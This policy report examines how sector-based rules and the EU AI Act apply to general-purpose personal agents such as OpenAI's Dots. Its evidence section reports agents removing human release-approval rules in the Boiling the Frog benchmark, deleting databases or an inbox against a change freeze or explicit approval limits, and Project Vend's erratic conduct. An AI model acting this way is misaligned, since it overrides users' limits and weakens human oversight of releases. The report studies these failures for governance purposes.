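# General-purpose AI agents and sector-based safety rules

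## What are sector-based safety rules, and what do they assume?

A sector rule applies only to one field of activity, such as finance, medicine or law. Bank supervision, the approval of medical devices and the licensing of solicitors all work through sector rules. Horizontal rules apply across fields, as data protection law does to both hospitals and car dealers. Most countries use both kinds, and many have relied on sector rules for a good part of their AI regulation. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 101 instruments, binding and non-binding, in places such as the UK, Korea, India and Israel. Twenty-five of them govern a single sector and contain about a quarter of all the provisions.

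General-purpose AI agents complicate this division. A general-purpose agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps and is not built for one kind of task. An agent asked to sort out someone's money may deal with a bank, medical letters and a court during a single task. A sector rule may then fail to cover the agent, cover it in a way that nobody can enforce, or work as it stands.

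### Why the law divides safety by field

Part of the reason is expertise. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, point out that each legal regime has its own community of experts, doctrines, precedents and norms, and that the law in each took decades to develop. For example, copyright lawyers have developed tests to distinguish a new creative work from a derivative copy, while the people who control chemical, biological and nuclear materials follow a precautionary principle and act before anyone is certain of the harm. These communities tolerate different amounts of risk and use different terms, so a method that works well in one field may do harm in another.

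The harms also differ between sectors. In *Regulating Multifunctionality* (2025), the law professor Cary Coglianese and the computer scientist Colton Crum compare AI with a knife. They observe that surgeons, airports and kitchens all have rules about knives, but the rules have little in common because different things go wrong in each place. The same is true of the fields an agent might enter. Compensation can make up for a loss on an unsuitable investment but not always for a wrong dose of medicine, and someone can permanently lose a right through a badly run lawsuit.

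Legislatures mostly licensed one occupation or product at a time, and amended each scheme on its own schedule. The Court of Appeal's *Julia Mazur & Ors v Chartered Institute of Legal Executives* (2026) traces the rules on who may run a lawsuit in England and Wales to Solicitors Acts that predate the Victorian era. The UK added credit broking to its present list of regulated financial activities only in 2013 and 2014. In December 2016 the US Congress removed some software, including software that encourages a healthy lifestyle, from the definition of a medical device. Nobody designed these schemes to fit together, and each has its own test for when it applies.

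### Three triggers

A sector rule's trigger is the fact that makes the rule apply. The three kinds that matter most here are a product's intended purpose, an activity, and the status of whoever acts.

Medical devices show how a purpose trigger works. Under US law, a product is a device if, among other things, its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. *Is my Product a Medical Device?*, a training module from the US Food and Drug Administration, applies this test to adult and infant diapers. Both protect clothing from urine and stool, but incontinence is a medical condition in adults and normal in infants. The adult diaper therefore has a medical purpose and is a medical device, subject to regulatory controls before and after it goes on sale, while the infant diaper is not a device. Similarly, a mobile app is a device if its maker intends it for a device function,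 whatever phone it runs on. Besides the maker's own description, the module counts how people label, promote or use a product as evidence of its purpose. The European Union's AI Act also uses a purpose trigger to decide which AI systems are subject to its main safety duties.

An activity trigger depends on what someone does. In the UK, a business that arranges a loan for a customer is usually engaged in "credit broking", for which it needs authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The FCA's *Secondary credit brokers* gives the example of a yacht broker who introduces a buyer to a lender. The introduction counts as credit broking even though the broker's main business is yachts. The FCA's *Apply to become a consumer credit broker* is addressed to vets, dentists, gyms and golf clubs because they too can act as credit brokers alongside their main business.

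The legal definition is wide. *The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Regulated Activities) Order 2001* lists introducing a borrower to a lender, presenting or offering a credit agreement, and helping a borrower with "preparatory work" towards one. But a person who introduces a friend to a lender needs no permission, because the rule applies only to someone who acts by way of business, as the barristers at Gough Square Chambers (2022) explain. FCA guidance also excludes some of the lesser activities, such as preparatory work, if the broker receives no fee or commission, but it does not exclude the introduction itself.

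Activity triggers have the advantage of still applying when the technology changes. US credit law, for example, requires a lender that refuses an applicant to give specific reasons, whether a person or a machine made the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls the financial sector's instruments the most developed of any sector's because they govern the decision rather than the technology. The US consumer finance regulator issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 confirming that the duty to give reasons applies when lenders use complex models. It rescinded them in May 2025, but the duty remained because it is set by statute.

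A status trigger depends on who is acting. The Legal Services Board's *Reserved legal activities* lists six kinds of work in England and Wales that only authorised or exempt persons may do, including speaking for someone in court, conducting litigation and preparing probate papers. Anyone else who does this work commits an offence, which carries a maximum sentence of two years in prison according to the explanatory notes to the *Legal Services Act 2007*. A party to a case may conduct it herself. General legal advice is not on the list, so a person can give it without a licence.

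The *Mazur* judgment of March 2026 shows how much the lawfulness of legal work can depend on the status of the person responsible for it. The Court of Appeal held that law firm staff who are not themselves authorised may carry out steps in a lawsuit, such as issuing a claim, if they act for an authorised individual who supervises them properly and keeps responsibility. In law, the solicitor then conducts the litigation. An unauthorised outsider who takes on that responsibility for a client who has no lawyer may be committing an offence, even if the claim form is word for word the same.

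Real regimes combine these triggers. The litigation rule starts with a list of activities and then applies a test of status, and the credit broking rule depends partly on whether the person acts as a business. Distinguishing the triggers is still useful because each depends on a different fact, and different people know those facts.

### How a general-purpose agent works

The EU AI Act does not define "agent", as *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), through which four UK regulators coordinate their work, gives a working description in *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026). It says an agent must be able to plan, remember and use tools. A tool is any outside service that the agent can operate, such as a browser, mailbox, bank account or filing system.

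A user gives the agent a goal, and the agent breaks it into smaller tasks. It picks a tool for the first task, acts, reads what comes back, stores what it may need later, and decides on the next step based on the result. It repeats this loop until it reaches the goal or stops to ask a person. An agent uses the information it finds to carry out a plan, which distinguishes it from a chatbot that only searches the web. The DRCF expects households to use agents as a "delegation layer": the user says "sort my bills", and the agent turns that into a series of steps across several companies' services. A personal AI agent is one that acts for an individual in this way, through that person's own accounts.

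An agent's next step depends on the result of its last one, so the person who sets the goal does not decide each step in advance. In a small 2025 experiment, the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine, with instructions to choose stock, set prices, manage inventory and make a profit. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that Claude found suppliers for speciality drinks that staff wanted, but also sold metal cubes below cost and offered to deliver goods in person, wearing a blazer. When someone pointed out that it was a computer program, it tried to contact the company's security team. Nobody who wrote the instructions could have listed these steps beforehand. The experiment is better evidence that a short instruction leaves most of the steps open than of how often agents go wrong today, because the sums were trivial and Anthropic's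 later trial with improved models went much better in its own offices.

### Knowing the field before the work starts

Sector rules work most smoothly when someone knows which field a piece of work belongs to before it starts. Regulators write their instructions on this assumption. FCA guidance for people who are unsure about their "proposed activities" tells them to ask whether they will be carrying them on by way of business. Applicants for permission to broker credit must submit a business plan. The FDA's *Step 1*, the first page of an online guide for software makers, tells them to identify their product's software functions before they begin, and then to answer the questions separately for each one.

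The maker of an app that reads blood glucose can write that list, but the maker of a general-purpose agent can write only part of one, because the rest depends on what users ask the agent to do and which tools they connect.

Risk assessment has the same difficulty. In a policy brief on agents and the AI Act, CERNAI (2026) writes that the traditional method needs a defined and stable purpose, a bounded set of foreseeable misuses, and harms whose probability and severity an assessor can estimate. It concludes that agents disrupt all of these. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the AI Act similarly makes the tacit assumption that a system has clear bounds when it is deployed. An agent's risks can change afterwards, when a user gives it a new tool or permission. In testing, an evaluator can check a hiring model against known outcomes because its task and inputs are fixed. Wang and colleagues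 explain that evaluators of general-purpose models fall back on measuring broad capabilities such as reasoning, which are often poor predictors of performance in a particular job.

How much the need for foresight matters depends on what triggers the rule. A purpose trigger requires foresight by definition, because it depends on what the maker intended. An activity trigger applies to an act such as an introduction to a lender whether or not anyone planned it, but the business needs foresight because it must hold a licence before it acts. With a status trigger, a qualified person must already have taken responsibility when the act occurs. A rule may therefore cover an act even though nobody has had occasion to meet its conditions.

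There is a reasonable case that none of this requires a new kind of law. Wang and colleagues do not regard generality as a problem in itself, since sector frameworks already govern lending, legal drafting and the other uses of these models. They object to rules aimed at the model, because a rule that must fit every use has to leave out the details that make any one use dangerous and rely on proxies such as the computing power used in training. They want regulators to focus on applications and consequences, and to use technical criteria only in narrow circumstances. (Proposals to regulate the developer instead start from the opposite concern.) The DRCF regulators also hold that AI agents fall within existing UK regimes.

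This argument is strong where a company chooses a use and then deploys a model for it, because the company knows its field and can look up the rules. Much of Wang and colleagues' discussion of the supply chain involves such a company. It is less clear what happens when the agent chooses the use partway through a task and the only other party is a private individual who asked for something else.

### A household task in five steps

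An invented example makes the difficulty concrete. A woman with a long illness asks a personal AI agent to put her household finances in order. She gives it access to her bank accounts, her mailbox and a folder of letters. The agent then does the following:

1. It sorts her bank statements.
2. It recommends moving her savings into an investment fund.
3. It applies for a loan in her name and moves money between her accounts.
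4. It reads her medical letters and suggests a lower dose of a costly medicine.
5. It drafts a court claim against her disability insurer and files it.

She mentioned only household finances in her request, and each step has some connection with them, but the work has gone from bookkeeping to investment, credit, medicine and litigation. Whether a sector rule applies to each step depends on facts the story doesn't include, such as which company supplies the agent, what that company says the agent is for, and whether anyone earns a commission.

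A change of field occurs when an agent's next action falls under a different sector's rules. This can happen in three ways.

The user may move the task into another sector herself, as the woman would have done if she had typed "take my insurer to court". She might not know the rules on litigation, but she would know that she had started a lawsuit, and so would any company that kept a record of her request.

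The agent may also move into the new field to pursue the goal it already has. Suppose the statements show that the medicine is her largest monthly expense. A lower dose would cut the bill, so the agent turns to the medical letters, even though she never asked a medical question. The change of field appears only in the agent's own plan, and she may not learn of it until she reads the suggestion.

In the remaining case, harmless steps add up to a regulated act. The agent works out her income, compares interest rates, fills in a form and sends her details to a lender. Neither reading a payslip nor comparing two numbers is credit broking. But UK law counts preparatory work towards a credit agreement as credit broking, as well as the introduction to a lender, so a business that did all this for a customer could start credit broking at some point in the process, and that point might depend on whether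 it took a fee. A supervisor who looked at each step separately might find nothing to object to. The DRCF describes a related risk, "bundling", in which an agent can gather data, compare products, accept terms and pay in one rapid flow, and the user does not experience each step as a separate decision.

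## Do agents move between regulated fields in the middle of a task?

Personal AI agents on sale in late 2026 can reach most of the fields in the household example. It is harder to establish whether they cross from one regulated field into another without being asked. Agents have reportedly exceeded their instructions in several cases, and in one large experiment they followed a user step by step into unsafe changes. None of these cases involves an agent taking up medicine, law or credit on its own initiative.

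### What the products can reach

OpenAI launched its personal AI agents, called Dots, on 29 September 2026, describing them in *Introducing dots* as "always-on agents built to handle everything". According to the Japanese edition of the launch page, OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), each dot runs on the GPT-6 Astra model, has its own computer in the cloud and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. Users can reach it through ChatGPT, text messages, Slack or Teams. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*, presents Dots as a competitor to Meta's agent, Muse.

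Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, reports that individuals generally needed a ChatGPT Pro subscription, which starts at $100 a month, to use Dots at first. On 2 December OpenAI added the cheaper Plus plan and opened Dots to subscribers in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, attributes the later European launch to the time regulatory approvals took.

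Dots can use more than their connected apps, because they can also sign in to websites through a password manager. Many people have online accounts with an insurer or a pharmacy, so a list of connected apps would not show every field that a dot might enter. In the US, subscribers can also let a dot buy things through a payment feature called Wallet, subject to their approval. OpenAI plans to give each dot an email address.

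Dots also start work that nobody has requested. OpenAI promises in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that they will "find ways to help before you ask". In one example, a dot notices an unexpected rise in an internet bill and looks for a better deal. In another, it sees that a television the user bought recently is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. Ortiz, who had been sceptical of agents, set one up and began to receive useful observations without entering anything else.

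These are ordinary consumer matters, but the same behaviour could lead into a regulated field with a different kind of bill. A dot that looked for a better deal on a car loan would be comparing credit, and in the UK a business that then introduced the customer to a lender could be credit broking.

### Finance and health features

General assistants have also gained features for particular regulated fields. In May 2026 OpenAI began letting US users connect ChatGPT to their accounts at more than 12,000 financial institutions. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 200 million people a month already ask ChatGPT about budgeting, investments and similar matters. Once an account is connected, ChatGPT can access balances, transactions, investments and debts. According to OpenAI's *Finances in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can also access credit reports through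 the credit agency Experian, and can help users pay off debt and review how their portfolio is divided.

OpenAI says that ChatGPT cannot see full account numbers or make changes to the accounts through this connection, and that the service does not replace professional financial advice. The access restrictions are technical limits that would prevent the agent in the household example from moving money this way, but they apply only to this connection. What a dot could do after signing in to a bank's website would depend on OpenAI's other safeguards.

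OpenAI's plans for the feature include two changes of field. With partners such as the tax software company Intuit, it wants to let a user go from a credit card recommendation to an estimate of her chances of approval, and then submit an application. A user who asks about the tax on a share sale could get an estimate and then book a session with a human tax expert. Both routes take the user from information into a more closely regulated activity within one conversation. However, the companies designed these routes themselves, so they know about the change of field in advance and can obtain any licence they need or hand the work to someone who has one. Wang and colleagues' case for regulating applications fits this kind of product well.

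In health, OpenAI's help pages list plugins for public healthcare data and for Epic, whose software holds patients' records for many hospitals. OpenAI has published at least one limit specific to this field. In ChatGPT for Healthcare, tasks that start automatically in response to an event are off by default. OpenAI tells customers not to use them for protected health information because they fall outside the agreement that US health privacy law requires when a company handles patient data on a healthcare organisation's behalf. This limit protects patient records in one product, but does not address whether a general-purpose agent should suggest a lower dose to someone who has shared her own medical letters.

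### Limits based on risk rather than field

OpenAI's earlier agent had a limit that roughly followed a sector. When the company released ChatGPT agent in 2025, a spokesperson told Sherwood News that the agent would ask permission before taking actions with real-world consequences, such as purchases, and would for the time being refuse high-risk tasks like banking.

The controls that OpenAI describes in 2026 mostly depend on what an action does. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* sets out four levels of permission for connected apps:

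- "Always ask" requires approval before ChatGPT reads anything from the app or changes anything in it.
- "Allow read actions" lets it read freely but requires approval for changes.
- "Allow low-risk actions" also lets it make minor changes without asking.
- "Allow all actions" removes the remaining prompts for supported actions. It is not available as a general setting, but a user may be able to choose it for a single app or account.

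OpenAI may require further review of an action that affects another service, exposes sensitive information or is difficult to undo. Its examples include sending an email, deleting a file, making a financial transaction and sharing health information.

These categories would cover some of the steps in the household example. Moving money is a financial transaction, and filing a court claim involves sending a document to someone else. The other steps are less likely to produce a prompt. If the woman had chosen "Allow read actions", the agent could go from her bank statements to her medical letters without asking. Its suggestions about the investment fund and the dose would be text in a conversation, which changes nothing in any connected app. So the agent could start giving medical advice without an approval prompt, even if the settings worked exactly as OpenAI intends.

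OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes two further controls: custom rules, through which users set their preferences, and a separate check before a dot acts. A user who foresaw a change of field might be able to write a rule against it, but the woman who asked for help with her finances had no particular reason to think about medicine.

### When the user changes the field

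Changes of field are easiest to document when the user requests them, because the request leaves a record. Someone who asks ChatGPT about her spending and then about her investments has changed the subject herself. The insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI over a claimant's use of ChatGPT in litigation, and that case also concerns help that a user sought.

*Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, May 2026) tests how agents respond when a user leads them from safe work to unsafe work. Agents worked in a simulated office where they could list, read and write files, and a simulated employee gave each one a series of requests. In most of the 157 sequences, the early requests were harmless and a risky one came later. The other 22 contained only harmless requests, as a control.

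In one sequence, the employee first asks the agent to summarise the files and explain how the company approves the release of new AI models. The agent then makes a legitimate edit, raising the minimum test coverage from 80% to 90%. Next, the employee mentions a deadline and asks what is holding up the release. Finally, the employee makes the risky request, asking the agent to change or remove the rule that a human must approve the release. A separate language model compares the file before and after this request. It counts a failure only if the file has reached an unsafe state that the researchers defined in advance, whatever the agent said in its reply.

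Across nine models, the agents made the unsafe change in 44.4% of 1,403 scored cases. (The paper's policy section gives 42.6%, but the counts for the individual models work out to 44.4%.) Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, 20.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite the highest, 92.9%. The rate was 23.1% for GPT-5.3 Codex and 41.7% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Unsafe changes were most common in the sequences about loss of control, such as the one above. In those sequences, the rate averaged 93.3% and was at least 70% for every model.

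Bisconti and colleagues suggest that the models may not have recognised these edits as dangerous, because they looked like ordinary office work. An agent that moves into a regulated field in the middle of a task might similarly treat a loan application or a court claim as routine paperwork.

Some of the sequences take place in settings that the EU AI Act treats as high-risk, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure. In those settings, the failure rate ranged from 10% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GLM 5.1 to 100% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. In the control sequences, the agents refused only five of 1,020 harmless requests in high-stakes workplaces. They were right to accept harmless requests, but the result suggests that a sensitive setting alone does not make an agent stop.

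The experiment tests something close to a change of field, but its failure rates are a poor guide to how often a current personal agent would enter a regulated field. The simulated employee makes every risky request, so the agent never has to decide to move into a new field. The researchers score whether a file becomes unsafe, not whether the work has come under a different sector's rules, and a recruitment sequence can stay within recruitment throughout. The models tested are also not the ones behind the leading products of December 2026, such as Dots, which launched with GPT-6 Astra.

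### When the agent goes beyond its task

In the second kind of change, the agent enters a new field to pursue the goal it already has. This kind is the hardest to address with sector rules and has the least evidence. The closest documented cases involve agents that exceeded their instructions.

One of them is Project Vend, Anthropic's vending machine experiment. For the later trial, Anthropic added a second agent to act as chief executive. Gardhouse and colleagues report that at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters the improved system gave away a PlayStation 5, ordered live fish and lost over $1,000, although the newspaper's headline put the loss at "Hundreds of Dollars".

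Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the agent, Claude, did some tasks competently and failed unpredictably at others, and that users could easily exploit it. The case is weaker evidence about whether agents change fields during a task. Claude stayed in retail throughout, and staff prompted some of its worst decisions, such as steep discounts. The account shows no unplanned step into a field with its own licence or safety rules.

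Bisconti and colleagues collect three more incidents from public reports. A coding agent from Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, affecting records for more than 1,200 executives and companies. A Cursor coding agent running on Claude deleted the production database and backups of a business called PocketOS. An agent built with OpenClaw, software for running a personal assistant on one's own computer, began deleting a Meta security researcher's inbox although she had told it to wait for approval.

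The OpenClaw case is closest to the household example, because a personal agent acted through an individual's own account and ignored a limit she had set. All three agents did serious damage, or began to, using the tools they already had, in the kind of work they were already doing. A rule against destructive actions without approval would address these failures in any sector, but it would do less about an agent that drafted a good letter to a court.

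*Boiling the Frog* includes a category called "scope expansion", in which an agent extends its goals or actions beyond the original task. Devstral 2512 made the unsafe change in 25% of these cases, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did so in at least 88%. A simulated user pushes the agent towards the change, although the category's name suggests that the agent acts unprompted. The figures therefore measure how readily an agent accepts a wider task, and may not show whether it would choose one on its own.

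### When harmless steps add up

The same experiment is somewhat relevant to the third kind of change, in which no single step looks like a regulated act. Agents failed more often when the risky request came after some harmless work than when it came first, and most often when it came between the third and tenth requests. GPT-5.3 Codex, which did fairly well overall, failed in 72% of the sequences that built up slowly.

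This pattern is consistent with the idea that earlier work makes a later step seem normal. However, the researchers used different sequences for different positions, so the risky requests may have varied in difficulty. They also ran each sequence only once per model. A stronger test would put the same request first in one run and tenth in another, and repeat both many times.

These sequences still differ from the loan in the household example. In the experiment, a single request contains the danger, and a supervisor who examined it could refuse it, whereas the steps in the loan case may become credit broking only in combination. OpenAI's planned route from a card recommendation to an application follows a similar sequence, but it is a product design with known stages, so it cannot show how often an agent would assemble such a sequence itself.

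### Measuring how often it happens

There is no clear case of an agent choosing to enter a new regulated field, but this is weak evidence that such moves are rare. People report visible losses, such as a database that an agent has deleted. They may not report an agent's suggestion of a lower dose, which may appear only in a private conversation and which the user may regard as good service. Researchers have also had few tools for detecting when an agent changes fields. Bisconti and colleagues compare their benchmark with 33 others and mark none of the others as turning the AI Act's categories into tasks for agents.

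The companies that run personal agents are best placed to measure how often agents move between regulated fields during a task. They could take a random sample of completed tasks, have specialists label the field of each action, and count the tasks in which the field changed. For each change, they would need to record whether the user asked for it, whether the user approved it beforehand, and whether the agent only gave information or also acted. The labels would have to be country-specific, since general legal advice needs no licence in England and Wales but may need one elsewhere. Dots already have a view in which users can follow, stop or redirect background work, according to Ortiz, so OpenAI must keep some record of what Dots do.

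Public documentation could help show which regulated fields each developer allows its agents to enter. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, by Leon Staufer and colleagues, documents the technical and safety features of deployed agents. A future edition could record which regulated fields each agent's developer excludes, and whether the developer enforces each exclusion with a technical control or only through its terms of use. This would still not show how often agents move between fields, because an agent may be able to enter a field but seldom do so.

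To test whether agents move into another field without being asked, researchers could give them the folder from the household example and ask only for help with the finances. The medicine would be the largest monthly expense in half of the runs and would cost very little in the other half. If the agents suggested a lower dose more often when the medicine was expensive, the financial goal would be leading them to give medical advice.

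The researchers would also need to check that the agents completed the ordinary financial work, because an agent that does not do that work will not move into medicine either. In *Boiling the Frog*, GPT-5.3 Codex's failure rate fell from 23.1% to 3.8% when it ran inside OpenAI's Codex software instead of the study's own, but it also made hardly any of the harmless edits that the user wanted.

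## How does the EU AI Act classify an agent that has no fixed purpose?

The EU AI Act requires a company that develops an AI system and markets it under its own name, called a provider, to classify the system before it goes on the EU market. The classification depends mostly on what the provider intends the system for, not on how often an agent changes fields during a task, which nobody has measured. Draft guidance from May 2026 would treat a broadly marketed agent as high-risk unless its provider consistently rules out the high-risk uses. Most steps in the household example would still not be high-risk uses, because the Act's list of such uses mainly covers institutions that make decisions about people.

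### Risk tiers and dates

The Act began as a 2021 proposal that sorted AI systems by risk. The Council and the Parliament then added a chapter on general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPTs, according to the European Parliament's timeline of the law, *AI Act* (2025). In the title of a 2023 paper, Claire Boine and David Rolnick compared fitting general-purpose systems into the Act to putting a square peg into a round hole. The added chapter gave the makers of general-purpose models their own duties, but a system built on such a model is still classified in the same way as any other.

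| Category | What puts a system in it | When the rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | A banned practice, such as harmful manipulation | Since 2 February 2025 |
| High-risk, by product (Article 6(1) and Annex I) | Its role in a product that EU safety law covers | From 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk, by use (Article 6(2) and Annex III) | An intended use on a fixed list | From 2 December 2027 |
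| Transparency duties (Article 50) | Contact with people, or generated content | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Everything else | None of the above | No duties of these kinds |

A system can fall into more than one row. High-risk systems face the strictest rules short of a ban. Their providers must, among other things, manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses and in August 2027 for products, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed both dates. According to AiActs' *Instant EU AI Act Compliance Tool*, the amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the first deadline.

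The most detailed guide to classification is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released for consultation on 19 May 2026. The privacy software company Secure Privacy said the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, but none appears to have come out by early December. Even the final version will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, however, the guidelines are likely to shape how the national market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act, read the rules on high-risk systems.

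Agents already on sale may escape the high-risk duties for a while, because the Act exempts systems released before a cut-off date until their design changes significantly. The European Commission's draft gives the cut-off as 2 August 2026 in one passage and as the date the high-risk rules start to apply in another. The difference could matter for Dots, which launched in Europe in December 2026, between the two dates. The exemption is unlikely to last long for a product that its provider keeps redesigning.

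### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

Article 3(12) of the Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends for it, including the context and conditions of use. The provider specifies this use in the instructions, promotional and sales materials, statements and technical documentation. These sources do not include user requests, so a user who asks an agent to do something new does not change its intended purpose.

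Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as a use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. If a provider sells an agent for household paperwork and a restaurant owner uses it to choose between job applicants, that is misuse in the Act's sense, even though the owner means no harm. The provider could probably have predicted this use.

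The distinction affects classification because the Act classifies systems by intended purpose. If the provider clearly designed and marketed the agent for household paperwork, the restaurant owner's use does not by itself make the agent high-risk. Foreseeable misuse becomes important after classification, when the provider of a high-risk system must assess the risks of both intended use and misuse.

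### Is the agent an AI system, and does a ban apply?

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that can operate with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as recommendations, content or decisions. A personal AI agent easily meets this definition. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* confirms that agents are not a separate category and that the existing definitions cover them. The Commission adds that its thinking on agents is still preliminary.

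The Commission considers the AI Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people the most relevant to agents. Both apply to a system that distorts someone's behaviour in a way that is reasonably likely to cause significant harm, even if the provider did not intend it to. The ban on exploitation covers vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. To comply with the bans, a provider may have to build safeguards into the agent.

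The woman in the household example has a long illness and may be short of money. If an agent exploited either fact to push her into a ruinous loan, the ban could apply whether the provider had described the agent as a financial adviser, a shopping assistant or nothing in particular. These bans therefore depend little on which field the agent is working in. But they cover only extreme conduct, so an agent that recommended an unsuitable loan through ordinary error would not break them.

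### The product route to high-risk status

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, which apply to products such as machinery, toys, lifts, medical devices and cars. Second, that law must require an independent body to check the product before sale. According to the European Commission, a manufacturer may sometimes avoid this check by following official technical standards, but the system is still high-risk.

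A system can be a safety component because its provider intends it to prevent or reduce danger, or because its failure would endanger people or property. The provider's description matters less in the second case. The Commission's example is an AI system that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Its purpose is to save energy, but it is a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide or a fire. A system that only schedules the heating is not a safety component if the worst result of a failure is a cold house or a high bill.

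Access to a smart home probably does not make an agent high-risk in this way, because a safety component has to be part of the product or intended to be part of it. An agent that changes the thermostat through an app seems more like another user of the thermostat. This would change if the manufacturer supplied the agent as part of the heating controls, since the Commission includes software updates, add-ons and remote services among the things that can be part of a product.

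Purely financial loss does not count as endangerment, so the woman's bank transfers would not bring her agent under Article 6(1). The suggestion of a lower dose might do so if the agent itself qualified as a medical device under medical device law.

### The list of high-risk uses

The other route is through Annex III, which covers eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
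- essential services and benefits
- law enforcement
- migration
- justice and democratic processes

Only particular uses within each area are high-risk. In employment, for example, choosing between job applicants is high-risk, but the European Commission considers that advertising a company as a pleasant place to work is not. The list of high-risk uses is exhaustive, although the Commission can amend it.

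The Act applies across sectors, but this list works much like a set of sector rules, each triggered by a system's intended purpose. A system is high-risk if any one of its intended purposes is on the list, even if its main purpose is not. The provider must decide whether the system is high-risk before releasing it, and the classification does not depend on whether anyone has yet used the system for a listed purpose.

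Human involvement does not change the classification either. The Commission reasons that a human reviewer cannot alter a system's intended purpose, and the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The approval prompts that OpenAI offers for connected apps might therefore help an agent comply with the high-risk rules, but they would not exempt it from them.

### Exceptions, and the bar on profiling

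Article 6(3) exempts some systems that would otherwise be high-risk because of Annex III. A provider can use the exemption if the system does one of four things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by grade.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, for instance by correcting the style of a finished text.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing the human judgement.
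- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as indexing documents or translating them.

The Commission reads all of these exemptions narrowly. A system that sorts visa documents into fixed folders can be exempt, but one that labels them "useful" or "less useful" probably cannot, because it evaluates them. Providers decide whether their own systems are exempt, but they must document their reasoning and register each exempt system in an EU database. An authority can overrule them and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

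None of the exceptions applies if the system profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, economic situation, reliability or behaviour. Predicting whether someone will repay a loan counts as profiling, but grouping people by age does not necessarily.

This bar would often matter for personal agents. An agent that organises someone's finances has to assess her income and spending habits, and one that manages her diary learns what she likes and where she goes. If such an agent fell within Annex III, its provider would struggle to argue that it never evaluated anyone. The bar does not affect systems outside Annex III.

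### Several systems working as one

The European Commission would treat linked AI systems as one system if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. This is meant to stop providers from avoiding high-risk classification by dividing a system into harmless parts. The Commission gives agentic systems that coordinate through linked actions as an example. A part that would qualify for an exception on its own would lose it in such a combination.

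The draft applies this to a system that helps judges with repetitive cases. One part extracts the facts of a claim and groups similar cases, another searches earlier judgments, and a third suggests text for the decision. The first part could be exempt as preparatory work if it stood alone, but the three together are high-risk.

This approach suits tasks in which harmless steps add up to something regulated, because the Commission considers the steps together. But the linked actions must together serve an *intended* high-risk purpose. If an agent combines several tools in a way that nobody planned, the rule on linked systems does not make that use intended. The classification of a general-purpose agent then depends on how broadly its provider has described it.

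### What a provider intends when it promises everything

In paragraph 12 of the draft, the European Commission considers a system that its provider presents as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions". If the provider's materials do not consistently limit the system or exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses and the system is high-risk. This applies particularly where the system's capabilities make those uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

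The Commission would look at instructions, contracts, terms of service, usage policies, marketing and technical documents together. Ruling out high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or general presentation promote them. Limits on use must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the materials.

OpenAI's launch slogan for Dots, that they can "handle everything", is close to the presentation the Commission has in mind. A ban on screening job applicants that appeared only in the terms would do little to offset that slogan if the launch page also showed a dot ranking CVs. The ban would carry more weight if the help pages, advertisements and technical documents all repeated it and no example contradicted it.

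Other parts of the draft are more cautious. In the passages on Annex III, the European Commission says that a system can be high-risk only if its intended purpose includes a listed use. In a footnote on recruitment, it adds that a tool for evaluating tenders is not high-risk just because it could be used to select a self-employed person. On elections, the Commission says that a system must be directed towards influencing votes, and that being incidentally capable of doing so is not enough.

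The passages are compatible if paragraph 12 concerns what a provider communicates and treats capability as supporting evidence. On that reading, a company that promises an agent for everything has specified a very wide purpose. A company that describes its product as a writing assistant has not specified hiring as a purpose just because the assistant can read a CV. The final guidelines could usefully clarify this, because many products fall between these two examples.

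### Decisions about a person and help for a person

Annex III mostly addresses the power of institutions over individuals, such as when an employer chooses among applicants, a lender scores a borrower, or a court decides a case. A personal AI agent usually works for the individual. The European Commission repeatedly treats AI that works for an institution differently from AI that works for an individual, even when the work is similar.

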